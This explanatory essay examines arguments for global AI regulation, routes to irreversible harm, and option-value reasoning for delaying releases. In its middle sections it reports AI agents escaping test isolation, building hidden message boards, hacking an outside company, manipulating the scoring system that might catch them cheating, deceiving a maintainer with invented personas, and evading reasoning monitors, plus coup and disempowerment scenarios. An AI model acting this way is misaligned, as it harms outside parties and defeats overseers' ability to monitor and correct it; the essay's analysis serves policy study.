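# Could global AI rules be enforced in time, and what does irreversible harm mean for policy?

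## What is the argument that AI must be regulated globally before it is too late?

Global regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules that many states agree on, and that bind them all, for how companies and governments may build, test and use AI systems. Few such rules exist. Most AI law is national or, in the European Union, regional, and most joint declarations by states about AI are not legally binding. A growing number of scientists, lawyers and heads of AI companies argue that this is too little for the most powerful systems, because those systems could do irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost or over a time that makes it pointless.

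States usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. A plane crashes, investigators find the cause, and the regulator changes the rule. The method depends on getting another try. Supporters of global AI rules fear that advanced AI might carry the world past a point of no return, the moment after which no available action would restore the earlier range of choices, so they want the rules first. Written out in steps, their argument runs:

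1. Some consequences of advanced AI could be irreversible.
2. National rules alone cannot prevent them.
3. States could agree international rules and enforce them.
4. Those rules could be in force before the point of no return.

Therefore states should agree them now.

Advocates seldom state the argument this plainly. Doing so is useful because any one of its four claims could be false while the other three are true, and what states should do would then depend on which one is false.

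### What the rules would cover

Most proposals of this kind target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions or help break into a computer network. Newer models soon surpass the current ones, so a rule that listed models by name would be out of date within months. Regulators want something they can measure, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

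Training repeats one simple step a vast number of times. The computer measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to shrink the gap. A common rule of thumb for language models is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Work on that scale needs buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can spot these more easily than lines of code. Capability also rises with compute, at least roughly. Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that AI has become more intelligent over several years as developers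 have scaled it to larger computers, and he regards the clever new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can switch the model off. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone copy, run and alter the model. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so a rule that takes effect a month after publication is too late to prevent that model's release.

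### What "binding" and "enforced" mean

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights, adopted the first such treaty on AI in 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Council of Europe's First Legally Binding International Treaty on AI* (2024). It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may become. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and commitments that states or companies adopt without legal obligation, such as an AI company's own safety policy.

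A framework convention lets states begin a treaty before they agree on everything. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes how states first accept loosely specified obligations and then fill them in through later agreements called protocols.

Verification, which people often confuse with enforcement, is finding out whether a party keeps a rule. Enforcement is penalizing breaches or rewarding compliance enough that parties keep it. If inspectors discover a secret training run in a country that promised not to conduct one, they have verified a breach, but nobody has enforced the rule unless other states act on the discovery. Dias and Sagoo argued in a 2024 article for Just Security that international law already applies to AI, but conceded that its enforcement mechanisms are notoriously scarce.

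### Who makes the argument now

Much of the present urgency comes from inside the AI companies. Pachocki published his essay on 6 September 2026, days after OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Based on internal results, Pachocki expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He thinks the next few years will likely bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones.

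Pachocki worries mostly about whether developers can check how a model behaves. They grow a model through training more than they design it, so they have to find out afterwards what it does. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Pachocki reports that this works less and less well. The reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise, and supervision may teach a model to hide things. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He does not think these problems are necessarily insurmountable, but he believes no lab has solved monitoring or alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

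Pachocki asks for shared safety bars, which are conditions every developer would have to meet before going further, and for voluntary slowdowns until those bars exist. Several companies already have such conditions in their own policies. He wants them widely mandated and enforced by third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he wants governments everywhere to treat international coordination on AI as a top priority. He does not choose among these enforcers or explain how any of them would deal with a state that refused. The problem he describes also makes his proposal harder to carry out, because auditors can only apply a safety bar if they can measure whether a model meets it, and he says one of the best tools for measuring this is getting worse.

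Pachocki also says the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. Kahn calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. It seems less circular than that, since defenders need much smarter models mainly if somebody else is going to build dangerous ones. The case for continuing rather than slowing down is therefore strongest if coordination fails and weakest if it works. Pachocki cannot know whether coordination will work, and he recommends a mixture of continuing and slowing down.

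Other insiders had made a similar argument in July, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that the US government should back an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace deliberately, because no single company or country can slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. By then the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all written that frontier AI needs regulation soon, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

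They agree less about who should be included. TechRound reported that at the June 2026 meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies, Amodei wanted the United States and its democratic allies to set standards and isolate adversaries such as China, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for broad access and against concentrating power. Whatever its merits, a coalition meant to isolate China is not global regulation, so Amodei can be called a supporter of global rules only with that qualification.

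Ten days after Pachocki's essay, Koh and Walton (2026) published *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argued that the technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. However, an executive's warning does not oblige states to act, so a legal case for regulation needs another source of duty.

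Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the risk that AI causes human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, familiar from environmental law, states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when significant harm is possible and delay may have irreversible consequences. They acknowledge that scientists generally agree the risk is above zero but have reached no consensus on its size. International lawyers dispute whether the precautionary principle has the legal status this argument requires. Even if it does, the duty falls on each state separately and does not determine what states should agree with one another or who would verify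 compliance.

Engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026) gives the plainest recent version of the whole argument in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, published on 2 December. He argues that companies and countries with stricter standards than their rivals fall behind, so limits on AI will fail unless they are global. He wants the leading companies to agree on limits and ways to verify them, then take the agreement to Washington, Beijing, Brussels and every other capital where developers are building advanced AI.

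### Where the argument can break

Some critics hold that societies will repair the harm AI does, as they have repaired the damage from earlier technologies. If they are right, there is no deadline. States might still want common rules, but they could write them at the usual diplomatic pace and learn from accidents on the way. The word "could" makes the first claim easy to accept but rather weak. Many disasters have a probability just above zero, and nobody proposes a treaty for each. To justify a treaty on AI, advocates need to show that the probability is high enough to worry about, or at least give a reason to act without knowing it.

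National rules might also be enough. The usual reason for doubting this, given in an article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog, is that AI crosses borders easily. A company can train a model in Silicon Valley and deploy it in Nairobi within seconds. Kenya can still forbid a service on its own territory, but it cannot stop a foreign company from training the next model. Competition is a better reason to doubt that national rules are enough. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice. A government that restrains its own companies faces the same competitive pressure from abroad.

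Still, the need for international rules varies with the problem. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* offers four factors for judging that need: whether harm crosses borders, whether developers can escape a rule by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to govern AI themselves, and whether national systems have to work together. If one or two governments could restrain every developer that matters, they should legislate at home at once rather than wait for a treaty.

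Another objection is that rivals would sign an agreement and cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard model of this problem, in which every party would prefer a general slowdown to a race, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Even getting signatures is hard, since the US government has rejected global governance of AI. Fauchet finds hope in the fact that several nations have nuclear weapons but none has used them in war since 1945. The comparison is weak because fear of retaliation explains a good part of that restraint, and because those nations did build the weapons, whereas the AI rules under discussion would limit the building.

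Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claim that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are right, states could detect cheating, though they would still have to be willing to punish it. If they are wrong, a treaty would bind only the parties that keep their word, and a careful state would do better to invest in its own defences and in agreements with countries it has reason to trust.

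Good rules can also come too late. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, Kahn reports, and treaties often take longer than that to negotiate and ratify. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign by scientists and former heads of state, asked in September 2025 for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Chesterman and Hall, who argue for an international AI agency in an article on Singapore Law Watch, admit that United Nations processes move slowly. Faster agreements tend to be weaker. States can adopt soft law in months because it isn't binding, and a framework convention comes sooner than a detailed treaty because its signatories have put off the hard clauses. Nobody can date the point of no return in advance, so nobody can show that a given timetable is fast enough. If a treaty would come too late, states should still act now, by taking measures that a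 few governments can adopt within months and by preparing to live with the damage.

Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the argument ignores the harm that global rules could do. Some opponents say this harm would outweigh the good, either because society would miss out on AI's benefits or because whoever writes the rules would gain power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised the concern about power in July 2026, when he presented wide access to AI as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. She adds that a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again before long if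 the technology is as good as its supporters think.

That would make over-regulation a mistake that states can correct. This is a strong reply when applied to societies, but a weaker one when applied to individuals, because delay can also do irreversible harm to people who die before a late treatment arrives. Amodei, who himself wants a slower pace, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

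## Which consequences of AI could not be undone?

Supporters of global AI rules are concerned with a harm larger than individual deaths, one that would leave the world unable to correct its mistakes. Every death is irreversible, but states do not negotiate a treaty over every product that kills people. Cars, for example, kill a great many people and remain legal everywhere. Whether AI could cause the larger harm depends on how it happens and on what would prevent recovery.

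### Three degrees of irreversibility

Human extinction is impossible to undo. Money and time would not help, since nobody would be left to spend either.

Some consequences of AI can be undone in principle but not in practice. The spread of a model's published weights is the clearest example. A government could in theory find and delete every copy, but the copies sit on private disks in many countries, and the search fails if it misses one.

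A company that has kept a model's weights to itself can withdraw the model, though it will lose some revenue and anger some customers. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted one of its internal research models, and restricted researchers' access to it, after the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Harm that people can undo in this way is irreversible only if undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay.

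A decision to hand work over to AI can be easy to reverse at first and nearly impossible to reverse years later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop building up human skills for work they expect AI to take over. A hospital that relied on an AI system for diagnoses could still switch it off after ten years, but the doctors who knew how to work without it might have retired.

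An irreversible act is not always harmful. Publishing an AI model cannot be undone, whether the model can only write poems or can break into banks. For each route to disaster, we therefore have to ask both whether people could reverse the act and whether they could repair the damage.

### Why most harm might be recoverable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case that societies will cope with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to treating AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and might become superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at most intellectual work. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

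Much of the argument depends on how quickly AI changes society. A new AI method changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. If he is right, harms will arrive bit by bit, while people can still notice them and respond.

The response does not have to be perfect, because defences work in layers. A fraudulent email has to get past the model's refusal to write it, the mail provider's filter, the recipient's suspicion and the bank's checks. Each layer sometimes fails, but an attacker has to get through all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, their overarching approach to catastrophic risk. In the full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute,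 they also want policymakers to prioritise reducing uncertainty. They warn that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, a rule that confined advanced AI to a few licensed companies would leave everyone else with weaker defences and make each company a single point of failure.

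OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) compares AI resilience with cybersecurity, in which software, standards and emergency teams reduced the risks of the internet to a level society could live with. It says that AI at roughly the level of late 2025 fits the "normal technology" view, but that superintelligence might spread at a speed humanity has not seen before. In that case, typical regulation could not be expected to do much.

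Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. Their description doesn't settle the concern about irreversible harm, which is about outcomes much worse than the median. Someone can agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still want protection against a one-in-twenty chance that it won't be.

Other critics reject the prediction itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other theses, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that controlling AI systems is sufficient without aligning them. Events since April 2025 favour the critics on the speed of research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He runs one of the companies concerned,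 and faster research does not prove that hospitals or ministries change any faster. Still, a dangerous model can do harm from inside a laboratory before other organisations adopt it.

Recovery also requires that someone come through the harm with the tools to repair it, a condition that is easy to miss in the comparison with electricity. The "normal technology" argument is much stronger for the routes below that leave people able to make repairs than for those that leave no one able to do so.

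### Publishing a dangerous model

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone after the first few downloads, even if researchers discover six months later that the model has a dangerous ability. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

Publishing a model can't be undone once others have copied its files, but it is harder to know whether the model will be dangerous enough to matter. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its August account of the July attack, OpenAI predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the attack. OpenAI competes with open models, and a measurement in the same account is more telling than its forecast. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could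 fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual surrounding software and standing instructions. Those protections are not part of the model's weights, so anyone who runs a published model can leave them out.

But defenders get the weights too. Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack, using open-source models on its own systems, when OpenAI's staff contacted it. A published hacking model also becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix the flaws it can find. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good answer for cyberattacks, because the attacker's advantage is temporary even though the publication is permanent. Their answer is weaker for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because nobody can immunize a population within a week. So the case for rules on publishing weights depends heavily on what the particular model can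 do.

### Agents that escape and persist

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, with little or no supervision. An agent's escape from its test environment would be irreversible only if the agent also kept running on computers its operator does not control, and hid or spread faster than people could remove it. Two incidents in July 2026 gave more evidence about whether agents can escape than about whether they can persist afterward.

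The larger one began at OpenAI in May, when the company was training several research models. Many of the agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. They found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that stores software packages, and some of them used the same service to reach the internet. In early July their activity crashed the service. The security team closed a loophole and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the notes. Another team had seen agents using it as a message board in late May, but the leaders handling the crash did not know the message board existed.

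By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many were stuck on a test of hacking skills. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents searched other companies' systems for help, broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

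Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. OpenAI's own alarm led to an investigation only on 19 July, 54 days after an agent had first reached the internet. The company began stopping the test runs and traced the connection to Hugging Face the next day. It reports no effect on customer data.

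The swarm was reversible because its agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop the runs. The agents had gained access to a few outside systems, including one account that they used as a relay and another where they stored data. But they were trying to pass a test, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they planned to survive. Some agents declined to join in. Others kept attacking Hugging Face even though they already had the right answers, because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had found them.

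That last detail worries the outside investigators most. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios that the agents turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. An agent trying to stay hidden would need the same skill. Cotra called relying only on securing test environments a losing battle, since agents will be much more capable in six months. Her team had six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at activity from 7 to 13 July, and relied on AI to read over 70,000 messages and files. One of the agents that helped them had taken part in the hack. The team does not believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this.

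OpenAI says the monitors it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. They were not running on these tests. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made it, and its chief scientist has warned that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less effective.

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic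 on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. The institute first reported that it had found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) later stated that there had been none.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, as testers commonly did, so this was not an escape. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. That is a lot, but the test conditions were far from ordinary use.

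*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agent had thought the whole thing was a game by replaying the episode in a simulation. A model on a long task periodically reads a summary of its own earlier work. The researchers edited that summary, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people.

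These were simulations, and some models may have recognised this, which is why the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment. Mythos 5 often wrote down bad arguments for believing that its victims were simulated. This matters for irreversibility because software that monitors a model by reading its reasoning can accept such arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, a monitor at Anthropic would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in an earlier incident.

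Incidents can also stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a testing partner's mistake had connected the models to the internet. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of records. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. This suggests such behaviour is rare, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the search provides little evidence of what agents do when they have it.

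Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents, with motives no better than those of the July swarm, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a terrible loss, but an economy could recover from it. The takeover would be irreversible only if people could not remove the agents, for example because the agents kept reinfecting machines or had got into the systems that companies use to build and monitor newer models.

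Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the events of July as support because, although several layers of protection were missing, others held and the damage was small. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Layers also protect best when they fail independently. A mail filter and a suspicious bank clerk are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but if the test environment, the monitor and the investigator's assistant all depend on similar AI models, one weakness may affect all of them.

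### Pathogens and attacks on infrastructure

Copies of a pathogen, like copies of published model weights, cannot be recalled once they have spread, but a pathogen spreads without anyone choosing to copy it. An AI model could give one person or a small group knowledge that used to require a trained team. They would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. After that, the outbreak would no longer depend on them or on the AI, so switching off the model would not stop it.

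*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that advanced AI would make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction dramatically more likely, because it would spread the ability to create destructive technologies while detaching that ability from the social and legal systems that hold people responsible. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn, or how often that person would fail at the laboratory work anyway. The July incidents involved computers, so they provide no evidence about biology.

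The deaths from a pandemic could not be undone, but humanity would probably recover, as societies have from plagues that killed a large part of their population. An engineered disease could be worse than any natural one, but the claim that it could cause extinction needs a further argument about how it could reach everybody. Several defences would limit the deaths. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, doctors can spot unusual cases, and governments can isolate patients and buy vaccines. OpenAI wants countries to coordinate on AI and bioterrorism, including on the use of AI to detect and prevent it. But vaccines may arrive too late to stop a disease from spreading. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and the virus had crossed the world long before that.

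An attack on electricity, water or payments is different, because engineers can rebuild what attackers break. The July events showed that AI agents can find unknown flaws and break into a competent technology company's live systems, but not that they can keep a power grid down. The worst case would be a simultaneous attack on many systems that depend on one another for repair, such as power stations and the communications their engineers use. People would die during a long outage, but the country would still have its engineers and its government, so "AI as Normal Technology" fits this danger better than any other discussed here.

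### A small group that takes power and keeps it

A coup is an unlawful seizure of a state by a small group. It might lead to lock-in, an arrangement that lasts because its beneficiaries can defeat every attempt to change it. Dictatorships have so far been hard to lock in because, as Kulveit and colleagues explain, even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Those people can refuse orders, overthrow the ruler or stand aside while others do it.

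AI could gradually remove the state's dependence on its citizens. Surveillance systems can watch more people than any secret police could, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. A state that can predict unrest can stop a protest before it grows. If taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, rulers lose less when they neglect their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and are less accountable to their populations.

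The comparison supports both sides. Iran relied largely on oil in the 1970s, yet its monarchy fell in 1979. But this happened after the army declared itself neutral, a decision that an automated army might never make.

Companies could take the same path. Aguirre imagines a few giant companies' AI systems absorbing much of social and economic life, after which the companies take over governments or governments take over them. In both versions, the people who would normally repair the damage, such as judges, officers, voters and strikers, have lost their power. If this happened in a single country, other countries could still put pressure on it. But the harm would be impossible to undo in practice if the group in control had such a large lead in AI that no outside power could resist it.

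No AI-enabled coup has happened yet, so the evidence consists of analogies and reasoning about incentives. Current AI would be too unreliable to protect a regime, since a model sometimes attacks against the instructions in its own notes. Research that makes AI reliably obey its operators would reduce the danger of escaped agents, but it would increase the danger of a coup unless somebody also limits what operators may order.

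If AI adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, courts and legislatures would have time to write such limits. But a plotter needs only the army and the police to adopt AI, not the whole economy. Wide access to AI may be a better defence, as Zuckerberg has argued. If so, publishing model weights would help prevent this irreversible harm, even though it contributes to others.

### Gradual loss of human influence

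People could lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because they need human beings. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but their labour matters more. In the United States, by their account, workers' share of national income stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work that firms need.

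Suppose AI does that work better and more cheaply. A firm that insists on human oversight loses to one that does not, so managers hand over more decisions. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the economy shifts towards what the owners of AI, or the AI systems themselves, buy. States adopt AI because rival states do. Even if elections continue, politicians may rely on AI to choose which laws to pass and to interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people might be richer than ever but have less and less control. In the "absolute" version, people struggle to obtain food and shelter because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

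*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of a similar path, which runs from widespread use of AI to the loss of paid work to people being unable to afford to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in that path, through managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

People who changed their minds would be trying to reverse the loss with tools that had stopped working. A strike achieves little if the employer does not need the strikers. A government that wanted to protect human jobs would face companies with growing wealth to spend on lobbying and persuasion, and any country that held back would fear falling behind the others. No single step is hard to reverse, but each one weakens the people who might reverse the next. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", and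 they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out most of what societies do. It contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He thinks the path may branch, reverse or jump, and that the largest disruption may come before the AI people expect arrives, from conflict over it.

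Jedlička is surely right that there would be opposition, but it might not win. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", so the dispute is about whether resistance would grow faster than people lose leverage. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the mechanisms, and the social conflict he expects could also do lasting damage. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but less reason to think that people could reverse it late.

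Slow adoption matters more for this danger than for any other. If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan expects, voters will have many chances to object while they can still withhold their labor or refuse to pay taxes. But this danger also develops slowly. Resilience usually means recovering from a shock, and here the harm may build up without one, through a long series of purchases that each seem sensible. There is little evidence either way. The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe are familiar, but no society has yet functioned without needing most of its people.

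### The routes compared

In the table, "warning time" is the interval between the first sign that outsiders could notice and the point of no return. Nobody has measured it for any of these routes, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Route | Degree of irreversibility | Warning time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of a dangerous open-weight model | Recalling the weights is impossible in practice; the damage depends on what the model can do | Months of testing before release, almost none afterwards | Strong that copies are permanent; moderate that published models will soon be dangerous hackers |
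| Agents that escape and persist | Costly but feasible to undo so far; impossible in practice if nobody can remove them | Weeks in the OpenAI case, though the company missed the early signs; perhaps less with agents that hide | Strong that agents can break out and attack; weak that they can persist |
| AI-enabled pathogen | Deaths are impossible to undo; societies would probably recover, short of extinction | Possibly none before release, then days or weeks | Argument only in Aguirre; the 2026 incidents do not bear on it |
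| AI-enabled attack on infrastructure | Mostly costly but feasible to undo, apart from deaths | Minutes to weeks | Moderate for break-ins; weak for lasting collapse |
| Small group that takes and keeps power | Impossible in practice if no force inside or outside the country can resist | Months or years while armies and police automate, then perhaps days | Weak: historical analogies and reasoning about incentives |
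| Gradual loss of human influence | Feasible to undo early, perhaps impossible in practice late | Years or decades, without a clear alarm | Weak to moderate: plausible incentives, a contested forecast and no precedent |

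## What does irreversibility change in a decision made under uncertainty?

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI before anyone knows which of these disasters are real possibilities. The standard method is to calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In the 1970s economists showed that people who apply this method carelessly too often make choices they cannot undo.

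### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, argued that an irreversible decision about land gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners build the road, they cannot get the forests back, but if they wait, they can still build it later, when they may know more about what the forests are worth. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

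The same reasoning applies to an AI system that nobody can recall after release. Suppose releasing one brings an immediate gain of $10 billion. If the system is benign, which has a probability of 0.8, it then brings another $100 billion. If it is harmful, it causes a loss of $300 billion. The expected value of releasing it now, in billions of dollars, is 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30. This is positive, so release passes a simple cost-benefit test.

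Now suppose researchers will find out within a year which kind of system it is. A government that waits gives up the early 10, but it can then allow a benign system and block a harmful one. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the government should wait, even though releasing at once also has a positive expected value.

Delay alone would not have helped. A government that waited a year and learned nothing would release the system anyway, for an expected 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. The gap between waiting with learning and waiting without it, 80 − 20 = 60, is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when one will learn more before having to make it. In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the general formula is

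E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where θ is the unknown fact, B(1, θ) is the later benefit of going ahead, B(0, θ) is the later benefit of not going ahead, and E is the average over everything θ might be. In the first term the planner learns θ and then picks the better option. In the second, the planner picks whichever option is better on average. Someone who learns θ can always ignore it and choose as before, so the quasi-option value is never negative. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

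The quasi-option value, 60 in this example, is slightly different from the advantage of waiting over acting, which is 80 − 30 = 50. Traeger (2014) separates the two in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to a government that has already decided to wait. The government's gain from waiting rather than releasing is smaller because it subtracts what the government gives up by waiting.

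### When waiting stops being worth it

In the example, waiting is better whenever the probability of harm times the loss exceeds the early gain, so even a small probability can justify waiting. With a loss of 300 and an early gain of 10, a 4% chance of harm would be enough.

The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If the government could recall the system before the harm occurred, releasing it now would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90, more than waiting. This is why it matters so much whether a company keeps a model on its own servers or publishes the weights.

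The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If a year of waiting teaches us nothing, releasing now is worth 30 and waiting only 20. But even an unreliable test can justify the wait. Suppose a test passes every benign system but catches only one harmful system in four. Waiting for that test is worth 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35, which is more than the 30 from releasing now. A pause in which nobody develops or runs such tests is hard to defend on these grounds.

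Sometimes people can learn about a system only by using it. A trial release to 5% of users is then a good compromise for some harms but not for others. If both the gains and the harm grow in proportion to the number of users, the trial followed by a decision is worth 77.5, almost as much as being able to learn without using the system. But if a single copy can do the full damage, as with published weights that help someone make a pathogen, the trial is worth only 20.5. That is worse than releasing the system to everyone at once, because the trial carries the full risk and postpones most of the early gain.

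Now suppose that a rival might release a similar system during the year, with probability r, and that the later benefit or harm falls on everyone. If the rival releases its system, a government that waited gets the expected 20 but not the early 10. Waiting is then worth 80(1 − r) + 20r = 80 − 60r, which is less than 30 once r exceeds about 0.83. A careful government that thinks its rivals will almost certainly go ahead therefore does better by going ahead itself, even if it would much prefer that everyone waited.

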